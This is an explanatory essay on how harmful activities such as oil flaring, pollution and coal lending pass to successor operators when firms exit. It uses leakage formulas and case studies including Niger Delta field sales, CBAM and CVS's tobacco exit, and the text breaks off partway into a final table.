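# When responsible firms exit: how harmful activities pass to less careful operators

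## What happens to a harmful activity when a careful firm leaves it

In January 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold the Umuechem oil field in the Niger Delta to a Nigerian company, Trans-Niger Oil & Gas. Satellite data had shown almost no routine flaring (burning off gas that comes up with the oil) there since 2013. After the sale the field flared about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group.

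When a firm stops a harmful activity, it may end the harm, reduce it, or pass the activity to someone who does more harm. The firm's own accounts look much the same in each case. Climate Home News (2026) reported that more than 60% of Shell's emissions reductions between 2016 and 2023 came from selling assets, while oil production at its former Nigerian fields went up.

An *exit* is a firm's withdrawal from a harmful activity, whether by selling the asset, closing it, refusing to supply a product, leaving a place, or pausing. A *successor* is whoever carries on the activity afterwards, by buying the asset or filling the gap in the market. *Leakage* is activity that moves elsewhere because a firm or a jurisdiction cut back. The *leakage rate* is leaked activity divided by the activity given up. At a rate of 60%, 60 of every 100 units given up reappear elsewhere.

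Under that definition, a rival's growth is leakage only if the exit caused it. Growth that would have happened anyway does not count, even when it closely follows the exit. The UNFCCC's *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies* (2025), a standard for carbon credits from the UN's climate body, also counts only changes in emissions outside a project that are attributable to the project, and it compares the project's output with a baseline scenario. A draft revision from July 2026 keeps the UNFCCC's definition.

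### The accounting

Suppose a firm carries out q units of an activity and each unit does harm h0. If the firm stays, total harm is q × h0. If it exits, successors take up a share L of those units (L is the leakage rate) and do harm h1 with each, so total harm is q × L × h1. Subtracting gives:

change in harm = q × (L × h1 − h0)

Exit raises total harm only if L exceeds h0/h1, the *break-even leakage rate*. The firm's size, q, affects how much total harm changes, but not whether it rises or falls. If q = 100, h0 = 1 and h1 = 1.5, the successor does 50% more harm per unit, and the break-even rate is 1/1.5, or about 67%. If 90% of the activity continues, harm rises from 100 to 135. If only 50% continues, harm falls to 75, even though the successor does more harm per unit.

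The table keeps q = 100 and h0 = 1 and varies the successor.

| Successor's harm per unit (h1) | Break-even leakage rate | Change in harm if L = 90% | Change in harm if L = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 125% | −28 | −60 |
| 1 | 100% | −10 | −50 |
| 1.5 | 67% | +35 | −25 |
| 2 | 50% | +80 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | +350 | +150 |

If a firm leaves a harmful activity and its successor does no more harm per unit, total harm can rise only if the activity grows. But a successor that does five times as much harm per unit cancels the benefit of the exit even if only a fifth of the activity continues.

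Often several operators take over the activity, and h1 is then an average weighted by how much each takes on. Suppose 60 of the 100 units go to an operator as careful as the firm that left, 30 go to one that does 2.5 times the harm per unit, and 10 disappear. Harm rises from 100 to 60 + 75 = 135, the same as in the first example, even though most of the activity went to an equally careful operator.

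Climate policy usually measures leakage in emissions instead of units of activity. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, divides the rise in emissions abroad by the cut at home. In the notation above that is L × h1/h0, and its break-even point is always 100%. The two measures are easy to confuse, but a 90% leakage rate in units becomes 135% in emissions if the successor emits 1.5 times as much per unit. Keeping L and h1 separate takes more work but is worthwhile because L depends mostly on the market, while h1 depends on who the successor is. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the US research institute Resources for the Future, makes a similar case for separating leakage of production from leakage of carbon, since production can move without emissions rising. It also points out that if emissions fall by 100 tonnes in one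 country and rise by 95 in another, the result is still a net gain, though not one that many policymakers would find attractive.

### What the firm would have done had it stayed

The term h0 is the harm per unit that the firm would have caused by staying. The firm's past record is evidence of h0, but sometimes poor evidence. A firm halfway through fitting gas-capture equipment would have caused less harm per unit than before, and one about to cut maintenance on an ageing field would have caused more.

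A sale in Texas shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. In March 2021 Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in the Delaware Basin, more than 100 of them, to Percussion Petroleum II, a small operator with private-equity backing. The wells had a flaring intensity (roughly, the share of gas burned off) of 11.7% in the six months before the deal, and the Environmental Defense Fund found no fundamental change in the six months after. Measured against the seller's record, the sale did not increase harm per unit. But over the same period flaring intensity across the basin fell by 38%. If Oasis would have matched that decline, h0 was about 7.3%, the new owner's flaring intensity was about 1.6 times as high, and the break-even leakage rate was 62%, well below the rate for a working oil field that changes hands.

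The Environmental Defense Fund interprets the case as a sale that stalled progress, which may be right. However, the similar producers in its own comparison group did not improve either. If Oasis would have behaved like them without the sale, the sale changed nothing per unit of production. The data do not show which comparison is fair, and Oasis already had a poor record in this basin.

Even the past record can be hard to establish. Premium Times' *Oil Companies Violate Nigerian Laws, Flare Gas, Face No Sanctions* (2026) describes flares lighting the sky over Umuechem "for decades", which seems inconsistent with a near-zero satellite reading from 2013 until the sale.

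### Three ways the harm moves

**The firm sells the asset.** The wells or furnaces keep running under a new owner, and L is near 1. The best evidence comes from Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, who followed 888 sales of polluting US industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They compared the change in toxic releases at each sold plant with the change over the same years at plants that stayed with their owners, and found no difference. Sold plants also survived at similar rates to unsold ones, and the combined pollution of buyers and sellers did not fall. In the formula, L was about 1 and h1 about equal to h0, so the average effect of a sale was roughly zero. Some sales may still have gone badly and others well.

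Firms under pressure are also most inclined to sell. Duchin and colleagues found that when environmental pressure on a firm rose by one standard deviation, the likelihood of it selling a plant rose by 54% in relative terms, compared with 9–31% for closing a plant or cleaning it up. Buyers were often the seller's existing suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could go on using the plant's output.

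L can exceed 1 if the buyer expands production. Climate Home News reported that Heirs Energies, which operates the block containing Umuechem, said it had doubled production there. If L is 2, the sale raises total harm unless the new operator at least halves the harm per barrel.

**Customers turn to another supplier.** The departing firm's plant may close, but demand for its product remains. The reduced supply raises prices, which gives other producers a reason to expand, sometimes after a delay and sometimes in another country. Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, call this market leakage. Their clearest example is a cutback by a government rather than a firm. Protecting old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest reduced the annual timber harvest by about 2.1 billion board-feet, and softwood harvests elsewhere in North America rose by 1.7 billion in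 response, a leakage rate of 81%. The policy would have done net damage if logging in the replacement forests was more than about 1.24 times as harmful per board-foot as logging in the protected forest.

Where customers find replacement supplies can matter more than how many of them do so. Balmford and colleagues also modelled two hypothetical projects that return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature, and assumed that other countries replace all of the lost crops. For soy land in Brazil, which is very rich in species, the local gain could be about five times the damage elsewhere, according to the University of Cambridge. For arable land in the UK, the damage elsewhere could be about five times the local gain, because the replacement crops come largely from countries with more wildlife to lose. If these simplified estimates are roughly right, the British project would do net harm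 once other countries replaced more than 20% of the lost crops, while no plausible amount of leakage would make the Brazilian project harmful overall.

**Production shifts to another place.** The same firm, or its competitors, makes the same goods where the rules are looser. Estimates suggest that carbon pricing, the classic example, causes less of this shift than people fear. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collects 25 modelling studies and reports leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut inside the scheme, so anything under 100% means that the policy reduced the global total. The rate can be negative because cleaner technology can spread to places outside the scheme. Studies of what actually happened have more mixed results. They find leakage through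 electricity trade between US states and through investment moving away from the European and Chinese schemes, but no consistent pattern in traded goods. Rates above 100% appear in the older literature. The IPCC cites one model with a range of 25% to 130%, where the high end depends on assumptions such as identical products and increasing returns to scale.

Leakage is probably higher than the 27% when a single firm acts alone. In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, leakage falls as a scheme covers more of the world's emissions, and one firm covers very little.

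The three routes can overlap. A company that closes a plant and sells the machinery has partly sold the activity, which is why the UNFCCC standard lists working equipment that passes to third parties as a source of leakage. The standard suggests that carbon-credit rules can require the owner to scrap the old equipment and prove it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious gap is unpaid clean-up. It counts units of activity, and an inactive oil well produces none, yet the well can leak methane for decades if nobody plugs it. When Apache sold some 2,100 Texas wells to Slant Operating in July 2021, 859 of them were inactive. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region. The Environmental Defense Fund calculated that Slant, at its ten-year average rate, would need more than 120 years to plug the inactive wells it took on.

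Exits can also remove the information needed to judge their effects. In the three sales that the Environmental Defense Fund examined closely, public reporting of flaring and emissions stopped once listed companies no longer owned the assets, and its analysts had to rely on satellite images and government databases. Shell told Climate Home News that it does not monitor assets after handing them to a buyer. L and h1 may therefore be hardest to measure in the cases where knowing them would be most useful.

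A firm's exit can also affect norms and law, in either direction. A public exit may make an activity less respectable and a ban easier to pass, but it may also reduce the pressure on the firm. In the study by Duchin and colleagues, firms that sold a polluting plant saw their environmental ratings rise, and their chance of facing enforcement action from the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped by about 5 percentage points, from an average of about 7%. Resources for the Future warns that fear of leakage can defeat a policy even when only 20 or 30 tonnes in every 100 would leak.

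The expected harm per unit in the formula can include small chances of catastrophe, but these are very hard to detect in practice. Suppose a successor runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that does 100,000 units of harm. That adds an average of 100 units a year, as much as all the leaver's routine harm in the worked example, yet in most decades no accident would happen. Shell sold the Nembe Creek oil field to the Nigerian firm Aiteo in 2015. Six years later, a spill there released 20,000 barrels of oil a day into the creeks for a month. Shell might have had the same accident, but an estimate of h1 from Aiteo's routine operations up to 2020 would have left out the risk of such a spill.

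Someone judging an exit therefore has to find out first what the firm would have done had it stayed, then how the activity could continue and how much of it will, and then who the successors are and how much harm they do per unit. Those answers give L, h0 and h1, so L can be compared with h0/h1. The next step is to consider clean-up, disclosure, law and the risk of disaster, any of which can overturn the result. Whether "someone else will do it anyway" is a good reason to stay is partly a moral question, and it is worth asking only after these steps.

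## Estimating how much of the activity will continue

The leakage rate after a sale is usually near 100%. When a firm closes a plant or stops supplying a product, the rate depends on how other producers and customers respond. Economists have a short formula for this case that needs only two inputs, and even rough guesses at them are more useful than assuming that the market will replace all of the lost supply or none of it.

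### The formula for a small producer

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in a quantity when the price rises by 1%. If other producers' elasticity of supply (es) is 0.6, they make 0.6% more when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity of demand (ed) is −0.4, customers buy 0.4% less.

Suppose customers buy 1,000 units a year and a firm that makes 10 of them closes. At the old price, customers still want 1,000 units, but only 990 are for sale, so the price rises until the gap closes. In this example, a 1% rise is enough, because it leads other producers to make about 6 more units and customers to buy 4 fewer. Other producers have replaced 6 of the 10 units, so the leakage rate is 60% and the net cut is 40% of the firm's former output.

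More generally, if the price rises by p per cent, other producers add es × p per cent of the market and customers give up |ed| × p per cent, where |ed| is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Together these must equal the output withdrawn. The share that other producers replace is therefore:

L ≈ es / (es + |ed|)

The price change cancels out of the estimate, and so does the firm's size as long as the firm is small. Even a tiny producer's exit reduces total output, because the small price change it causes affects the whole market. In this example, the exit of a firm with 0.01% of sales moves the price by only 0.01%, but other producers still don't replace 40% of the firm's output.

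The last column of the table links the formula to the break-even rate by showing how much harm per unit, relative to the firm that left, the replacement producers would have to cause to cancel the benefit of the exit.

| Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand | Leakage rate | Replacement harm that cancels the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 33% | 3.0 times |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 60% | 1.7 times |
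| 2.0 | −0.4 | 83% | 1.2 times |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 86% | 1.2 times |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | 33% | 3.0 times |

Leakage depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. For example, the formula gives the 81% leakage from logging limits in the Pacific Northwest if other producers respond to price about four times as strongly as customers do.

The rate is lower for a larger firm because the remaining producers start from a smaller base. If the firm has market share s, es × (1 − s) replaces es in the formula. With a 40% share, the 60% in the example drops to about 47%. This estimate is rough, since a large exit moves the price a long way and elasticities may not stay constant, but it helps explain why a joint exit by many firms leaks less than exits by the same firms acting alone.

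The formula also assumes that products are interchangeable and that customers respond only to price. It cannot give a rate above 100%, so it does not cover cases where a buyer doubles a plant's output.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Competitors replace an exiting firm's output fastest when they have spare capacity. A competitor with idle machines can fill an order in weeks, while one already at full capacity has to build more. Where entry is easy, higher prices also attract new firms, but this takes longer.

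The leakage rate therefore depends on how long after the exit it is measured. If the elasticity of demand stays at −0.4 while the elasticity of supply rises from 0.2 in the first year to 2.0 after ten years, leakage rises from 33% to 83%. If customers have also found substitutes by then, and the elasticity of demand has moved to −1.2, the ten-year rate is about 63%. For goods that competitors can easily copy, the long-run rate is probably higher than the first-year rate, so an estimate based on the first year would understate leakage.

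Leakage is lower when skills are scarce and suppliers are few, because a higher price then leads to little extra output. US states, for instance, have struggled to replace the makers of execution drugs, partly because few companies were willing to supply them. Leakage is also low if nobody else can get a licence, but it may be close to 100% if the regulator gives the firm's old licence to the next applicant.

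Published elasticities exist for many commodities. Where they don't, a firm can ask its largest customers where they would buy next and check whether those suppliers have idle capacity. The estimate will usually be a range, such as 50–80%, which may be enough to tell whether the exit reduces harm. If the likely successors do 1.1 times as much harm per unit, the break-even rate is 91%, so the exit reduces harm anywhere in that range. Some courts have rejected the unsupported assumption that the market would replace all the lost supply.

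### Carbon leakage between jurisdictions

*Carbon leakage* is a rise in emissions outside a jurisdiction that its own climate policy causes. Economists usually describe three channels:

- **Competitiveness.** A carbon price raises costs for producers inside the jurisdiction, and producers outside take some of their sales.
- **Fuel prices.** Factories that pay for carbon burn less coal, oil and gas. World fuel prices fall a little, and people elsewhere burn more.
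- **Investment.** Companies build their next plant where carbon is cheaper. This can take decades to show up.

The fuel-price channel also applies when a single firm stops buying something. The numerator of the formula is then the demand elasticity, so other buyers take up |ed| / (es + |ed|) of what the firm gave up, or 40% with the elasticities in the first example.

Leakage averaged 27% in the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed. However, *Pollution Haven Next Door* (Zhang, 2025) reports that studies comparing countries after the fact rarely find that dirty industries moved on a large scale. Battery recycling is an exception, with evidence of a shift between the United States and Mexico. *The impact of emissions trading schemes on trade* (Klement, 2026) describes research by Angelo de Santis and colleagues, who found that, contrary to the simple prediction, imports from within the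 EU rose as the bloc phased in its carbon market. Klement's explanation is that common rules made trade easier by enough to outweigh the cost of carbon.

Models tend to predict more leakage than later studies have found, for several reasons. Models often impose a substantial carbon price on everyone, whereas real schemes started with low prices and generous exemptions. Zhang points to high trade costs and to productivity differences between countries, which can outweigh the savings from laxer rules. Statistical studies also miss channels that models include. They typically compare regulated plants with unregulated ones, but cheaper fuel reaches both groups, so the comparison misses most of its effect. It also misses investment decisions that play out after the data end. So the low leakage found under past policies is not good evidence that a high carbon price would cause little leakage.

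Relocation is easier to detect within a single country, where goods and capital move freely. Zhang studied a Chinese programme that in 2002 required 66 cities to meet air-quality targets, using data from 1998 to 2007 and distant cities for comparison. Neighbouring cities outside the programme increased their sulphur dioxide emissions and industrial output, mainly in polluting sectors. State-owned companies accounted for most of the shift, which Zhang attributes to provincial governments moving production around. A formula based on market prices would have missed this. The effects for other companies were small and statistically insignificant.

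### Leakage inside the same firm

A firm that cuts back at one plant may produce more at another. The best-documented example comes from California, which started a cap-and-trade scheme in 2013. Large plants there need an allowance for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and the state limits the number of allowances. In *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021) followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed US firms from 2010 to 2015. They separated firms that had difficulty raising outside money from those that did not, using financial data from at least three years before the scheme began.

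The financially constrained firms cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. But they increased emissions at their plants elsewhere by 29% relative to the plants of firms with no presence in California. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%. Firms with easier access to money made no detectable change in California or elsewhere.

Spare capacity seems to be the main reason. The constrained firms had more underused plants, and they moved output to plants that did similar work, often in nearby or less regulated states. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8% over three years and raised them by more than 10% at some of its largest refineries elsewhere, including Louisiana and Texas.

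The evidence is stronger for the direction of the shift than for its exact size. A 21% rise is the top of the range that Bartram and colleagues report, and it is more than a simple transfer between equally clean plants would produce. Some of the extra output may also have displaced production by rivals, which would not show up in a study of each firm's own emissions.

International evidence is less discouraging. *Exporting pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studied where multinational firms emit carbon dioxide. The data covered 1,970 large listed firms with headquarters in 48 countries, from 2008 to 2015. When environmental policy in a firm's home country was stricter by one standard deviation, the firm emitted 29% less at home and up to 43% more abroad, but its worldwide emissions were still lower. These figures come from *Pollution is Moving to Less-Regulated Countries*,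 Advisor Perspectives' summary of the 2020 working paper.

These percentages apply to different starting amounts, so they do not mean that leakage was above 100%. A firm that emits 70 units at home and 30 abroad would cut about 20 and add about 13, a leakage rate of roughly 64%. If it started with 50 in each place, it would cut 14.5 and add 21.5, and its total would rise. The fall in worldwide emissions suggests that these firms initially emitted mostly at home. The percentages are also associations across firms and countries, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a comparison around a single policy change.

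*Intra-firm pollution leakage and redistribution of pollution exposure* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured a leakage rate directly. It studied China's Top 1000 programme, which required large industrial plants to save energy, and used ownership records for 2001–2010 to find other plants in the same business groups. For sulphur dioxide and coarse dust, 27% of the reduction at regulated plants reappeared at affiliated plants. The match with the 27% average in carbon models is a coincidence. The Chinese figure covers only leakage within business groups, so any growth at independent competitors would add to it.

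The affiliated plants were more often near poor rural communities with weaker medical services and less health insurance, so Jia and colleagues calculate that the leakage in health costs was higher than 27%. The harm per tonne was higher at the new location, even though the owner was the same.

Anyone judging a plant closure should therefore ask for output and emissions figures from the firm's other plants before looking at its competitors. Those figures are also much easier to get than an estimate of market elasticity.

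### Free allowances and the EU's border charge

Governments have two main tools against carbon leakage. The older one is giving exposed industries free emission allowances. A steelmaker that receives most of its allowances for free has only a small extra cost to pass on, so foreign rivals gain less of an advantage. It still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell any allowances it does not need. But steel stays cheap, so customers have little reason to use less of it or switch to something cleaner.

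The newer tool, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), charges importers of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser for the emissions from making them, at a price linked to the EU's own carbon market. The charge entered its definitive phase in January 2026 and is gradually replacing free allowances, with the full charge due in 2034 (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). Importers can deduct carbon prices already paid abroad. Haas (2026) reported in November that the detailed rules recognise Turkey's carbon market (*EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

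It is too early for evidence on leakage. Importers have not yet bought any certificates, because sales for 2026 imports start on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first results concern prices. Market analysts cited in *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026) reported that EU prices rose in January 2026 by €13 a tonne for flat steel and €9 for long steel. Neder, who writes for the climate campaign group Sandbag, says this was well above the increase in EU steelmakers' net carbon costs. The free allowances that the iron and steel industry lost in 2026 were worth only about €230 million. If Neder is right, the charge lets EU producers raise their prices without losing sales to imports, as its designers intended. However, steel prices change for many reasons, and one month's increase is weak evidence of where production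 will end up.

Sandbag concludes that European industry no longer needs so much free allocation, but the European Commission's July 2026 review of the carbon market would increase it.

Exporters can weaken the charge by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would owe about €1.4 billion in 2034 if their goods had average Chinese emissions, but only about €300 million if China reserved its cleanest products for the EU. They might even gain overall, because EU prices would be higher. The exports covered by the charge make up only 0.8% of China's flat steel production, so this switch would require little change in the industry as a whole. A draft amendment from the Council of the EU (2026) lists redirecting low-emission goods among the practices that could undermine the charge.

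Leakage can also move down the supply chain. If the EU charges for steel but not for products made from it, manufacturers abroad can use high-carbon steel and export the finished goods to the EU. The Council gave this reason for extending the charge in a June 2026 position, which the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY reposted. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) reports that the two institutions provisionally agreed in December to add 417 such products from January 2028, along with an emergency brake for price spikes. The extended charge would still not address the fuel-price channel or, because it applies only to imports, help EU producers that compete in export markets.

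Many developing countries object to the charge itself. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for imposing it unilaterally, according to *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026). Critics also say it is unfair to poorer countries and constrains their industrial development. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes higher costs and weaker European demand for small Indian steel exporters.

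Within the EU, Romania, Latvia and Greece worried about fertiliser prices, while Germany worried about bureaucracy, according to Agence Europe's *Political agreement in principle in EU Council on extending CBAM*. A simplification deal has already reduced the bureaucracy by exempting 90% of importers, while still covering 99% of the emissions from the main imported goods, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*.

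### CVS stops selling cigarettes

In September 2014 the US pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,700 stores. Petrol stations, supermarkets and other pharmacies, often close by, still sold cigarettes and could easily order more. The formula would predict a leakage rate close to 100%.

CVS's own researchers found a larger effect. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, followed 8,952 households that recorded their shopping. Those that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them for at least six months than those that had never bought them there. But the CVS-only group had just 185 households, and they were relatively light buyers. Households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than those that had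 never bought them at CVS.

Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with three states where it had no stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs (confidence interval 39 to 152 million) over eight months, a 1% drop in sales. CVS paid for the study, and all of its authors worked there at the time.

This gives a rough leakage rate. Pharmacies of all kinds made about 4.5% of US cigarette sales in 2009, according to *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022). If CVS made a third of those sales, it gave up about 1.5% of the market, and a 1% fall in total sales means that other shops replaced only a third of what it had sold. If CVS made all of them, other shops replaced almost 80%. Including the confidence interval widens the range to between slightly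 below zero and about 90%.

There are also reasons to doubt the 1% itself. Sales did not drop when CVS stopped selling cigarettes. The gap in sales between the two groups of states opened gradually, which could reflect some other difference between them. The study's estimate of about five fewer packs per smoker would also be closer to 3% of consumption for someone who smokes 14 cigarettes a day, the average among daily smokers in the sample Phillips and colleagues used. A fall of that size would probably exceed CVS's entire cigarette sales.

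Independent studies suggest a smaller effect. Phillips and colleagues used a government survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas and found no significant change among daily smokers, who made up 78% of the sample. Where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, occasional smokers cut the number of cigarettes they smoked on smoking days by about 29% relative to areas without CVS. But they had averaged only four cigarettes on those days, so the total reduction was small. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) reports a 2.2% increase in attempts to quit in counties with many CVS stores, and no effect on whether people smoked daily or occasionally.

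The most likely explanation is impulse buying. Surveys suggest that 11–30% of cigarette purchases are unplanned, and customers who came in for something else, such as shampoo, no longer saw cigarettes behind the till. Daily smokers went to another shop. An exit can therefore reduce consumption without changing the price. The formula leaves out this effect, though it was probably small here.

### Banks stop lending to coal

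In 2020 the finance chief of the mining company Whitehaven Coal described its banking relationships as strong. By 2023 he said coal producers found it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside funding. Green and Vallee (2024) quote both remarks in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, their study of what happened when banks around the world restricted lending to coal.

Green and Vallee scored the strictness of each bank's policy on coal, then measured each coal company's exposure to these policies through the banks it had used before the policies existed. Companies in the same country had different banks, which helps to separate the effect of the policies from a general decline in coal. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a company's annual debt issuance by 20%, and Green and Vallee found no statistically detectable switch to banks without such policies. Exposure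 did not predict whether a coal power plant would retire before 2015, but after 2015 a plant with one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to retire in any given year.

Other studies have found much more replacement, or no effect at all. Green and Vallee cite research finding that borrowers fully replaced the credit they lost under Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop certain industries. Only a small set of banks took part, whereas the banks that adopted coal policies had provided 60% of the coal industry's debt. With the elasticities from the first example, leakage would fall from 60% to about 38% if the exiting firms held 60% of the market. Coal loans are also harder to replace, according to Green and Vallee, because coal projects need a lot of borrowed money and a new bank has to learn about a borrower that the old bank already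 knew. Selling shares in a large listed company has much less effect, because other investors can easily buy them.

The estimate also depends on whether banks follow their own policies. An earlier study by Haushalter, Henry and Iliev found that banks that had promised to stop financing mountaintop-removal coal mining did not reduce their lending to the companies involved.

Even when no other bank steps in, some of the harm continues, because people still need electricity after a coal plant closes. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had avoided about one gigatonne of emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, but this estimate left out emissions from replacement power. They suggested halving it, since coal plants emit nearly twice as much per unit of electricity as the average power source. In the terms used earlier, leakage of electricity was 100%, but the successors did about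 half as much harm per unit. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction at 0.62 gigatonnes.

That estimate may still be too high. If closures at exposed companies raised power prices, owners of coal plants with other lenders had a reason to keep them open longer. The study would then count those plants' survival as part of the policies' effect, when it was actually leakage.

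## Checking whether the new owner causes more harm

When a firm sells a plant or an oil field, most of the activity continues, so the effect of the exit depends mainly on whether the buyer does more harm per unit of output. The simplest test is to compare the asset's pollution before and after the sale, but pollution also changes for reasons unrelated to ownership, such as a recession, a new regulation or cheaper filters.

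Researchers therefore compare assets that were sold with similar assets that were not. Suppose a plant released 100 tonnes of a chemical a year before its sale and 90 tonnes after it, while similar unsold plants went from 100 to 80. The sold plant's releases fell by 10 tonnes, but they are 10 tonnes higher than if it had kept pace with the others. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. It works only if the sold plant would have kept pace under its old owner. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable if releases from both groups followed similar trends in the years before the sale.

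The choice of years can also mislead. If a firm sells a plant after a bad accident, releases will probably fall the next year whoever owns it, so a comparison with the accident year makes the buyer look good. Comparing several years before the sale with several years after it reduces this problem.

It also helps to look at harm per unit of output as well as total harm, because a buyer that expands production can raise pollution without running the plant any worse.

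### Polluting plants in the United States

The study by Duchin and colleagues is still the strongest test, partly because of its data. US plants in certain industries with at least ten employees must report their releases of more than 600 toxic chemicals, and the requirement continues when a plant is sold. The 888 sales involved 1,105 plants, mostly in heavily polluting industries such as chemicals and metal products.

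Duchin and colleagues matched sold plants with unsold ones in the same industry and state. They found no difference in toxic releases between the two groups, either in total or relative to production. The result was the same when they weighted the chemicals by toxicity. Buyers also did about as much to prevent and treat waste as the owners of unsold plants. Releases stayed roughly flat in both groups, so similar declines in both do not explain the result.

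In the published article, Duchin and colleagues write that pollution levels "do not decline" after a sale. The main estimates show a slight increase, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against a company's claim that a sale cut pollution, but it gives little support to critics who say the sale made things worse.

The tests could still have missed smaller effects. According to the manuscript, they could detect a change of about 2–3% of a standard deviation. Releases are very unequal, with an average of 16,893 pounds per chemical per year and a median of only 483. The standard deviation is probably much larger than the average, so 2–3% of it could be a substantial change at a typical plant.

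An early draft by Duchin and colleagues, from March 2022, covered 719 sales and reported that releases per employee rose by 11–14% at sold plants. They repeated the figure in an interview with ProMarket, and it still circulates. The ratio rose because buyers cut jobs while releases stayed the same. The later version divides releases by production instead and finds no change.

According to the manuscript, plants in the most polluting quarter were more likely to be sold than those in the least polluting quarter, by a margin equal to 45% of the average sale rate. An environmental incident, such as a fine or public criticism, almost doubled a firm's chance of selling a polluting plant, but did not lead firms to sell their non-polluting businesses. Social and governance incidents had no detectable effect.

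Compared with sellers, the plants' buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have a sustainability rating. They were also somewhat less likely to have had a recent environmental incident. These differences are modest. Buyers' average risk of default was lower than sellers', which suggests that most sellers were not selling plants to companies too poor to pay for damage. The main sample leaves out private equity and other financial buyers, but pollution did not fall when Duchin and colleagues included them either.

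**What sellers gain.** In the manuscript, sellers' environmental ratings rose by about 27% of a standard deviation, and the cost of enforcement actions against them fell to roughly 5% of its earlier level. Part of that fall must be automatic, since a regulator rarely fines a firm for a plant it no longer owns. The higher ratings are harder to defend, because total pollution had not changed. Sellers were also about 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements when presenting results to investors. Share-price returns when a sale was announced were 3–4 percentage points higher for the most polluting plants than for the least polluting.

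### Emissions that leave Europe

Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, looked at carbon emissions worldwide. They estimate that sales since the 2015 Paris Agreement have moved 369 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to new owners, mainly from Europe to the rest of the world. (CO2-equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

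The estimated 369 million tonnes are emissions that changed owners, so the figure is closer to q in the earlier formula than to the change in harm. If the buyers ran everything as the sellers had, the global total would not change. If the buyers emitted 10% more, it would rise by about 37 million tonnes.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Berg, Ma and Streitz found that large emitters cut their emissions by about 11–15% after the Paris Agreement, relative to listed firms that attract less attention. Most of this came from selling assets rather than closing them. Large emitters became 9 percentage points more likely to sell polluting assets, an increase of over 75%, and the researchers found no sign that the firms did more to cut emissions in other ways.

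### Three thousand oil and gas deals

Oil and gas fields could differ from US factories because many are in countries with weak public reporting. In *Transferred Emissions*, a 2022 report for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), Malek, Baxter and colleagues classified 2,995 deals from 2017 to 2021 by whether the buyers and sellers had a net-zero target, a methane target or a pledge to end routine flaring, or belonged to a partnership for measuring methane.

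Deals in which the seller had a commitment that the buyer lacked grew from about 10% of all deals in 2018 to 15% in 2021, and from 15% to 30% by value. Malek and colleagues also counted every sale from a listed company to a private one as a risk, because private companies usually disclose less. Together the two groups made up 34–43% of deals each year from 2018. Over the whole period, 886 deals moved assets from listed to private companies and 541 went the other way.

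These numbers measure promises and disclosure, not emissions. Malek and colleagues also applied the commitments companies had in early 2022 to earlier deals, so a sale in 2017 could count as a loss of commitment even if the seller adopted its target four years later. They did this mainly because they considered current commitments a better guide to how a company will run an asset from now on, but it makes the figures less useful for judging what sellers gave up at the time.

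The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) worked with two data firms, ESG Dynamics and Capterio, to see what happened at the assets themselves. EDF's summary of the findings, *Oil and Gas M&A is Undermining the Energy Transition* (2022), refers to four assets, but the full report has only three case studies. FIRSTonline's account of the launch includes the fourth, BP's sale in Egypt's Gulf of Suez.

| Sale | Result after the sale | Reason for caution |
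| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache to Slant, Texas | Slower plugging of inactive wells | Slant had owned the wells for less than a year |
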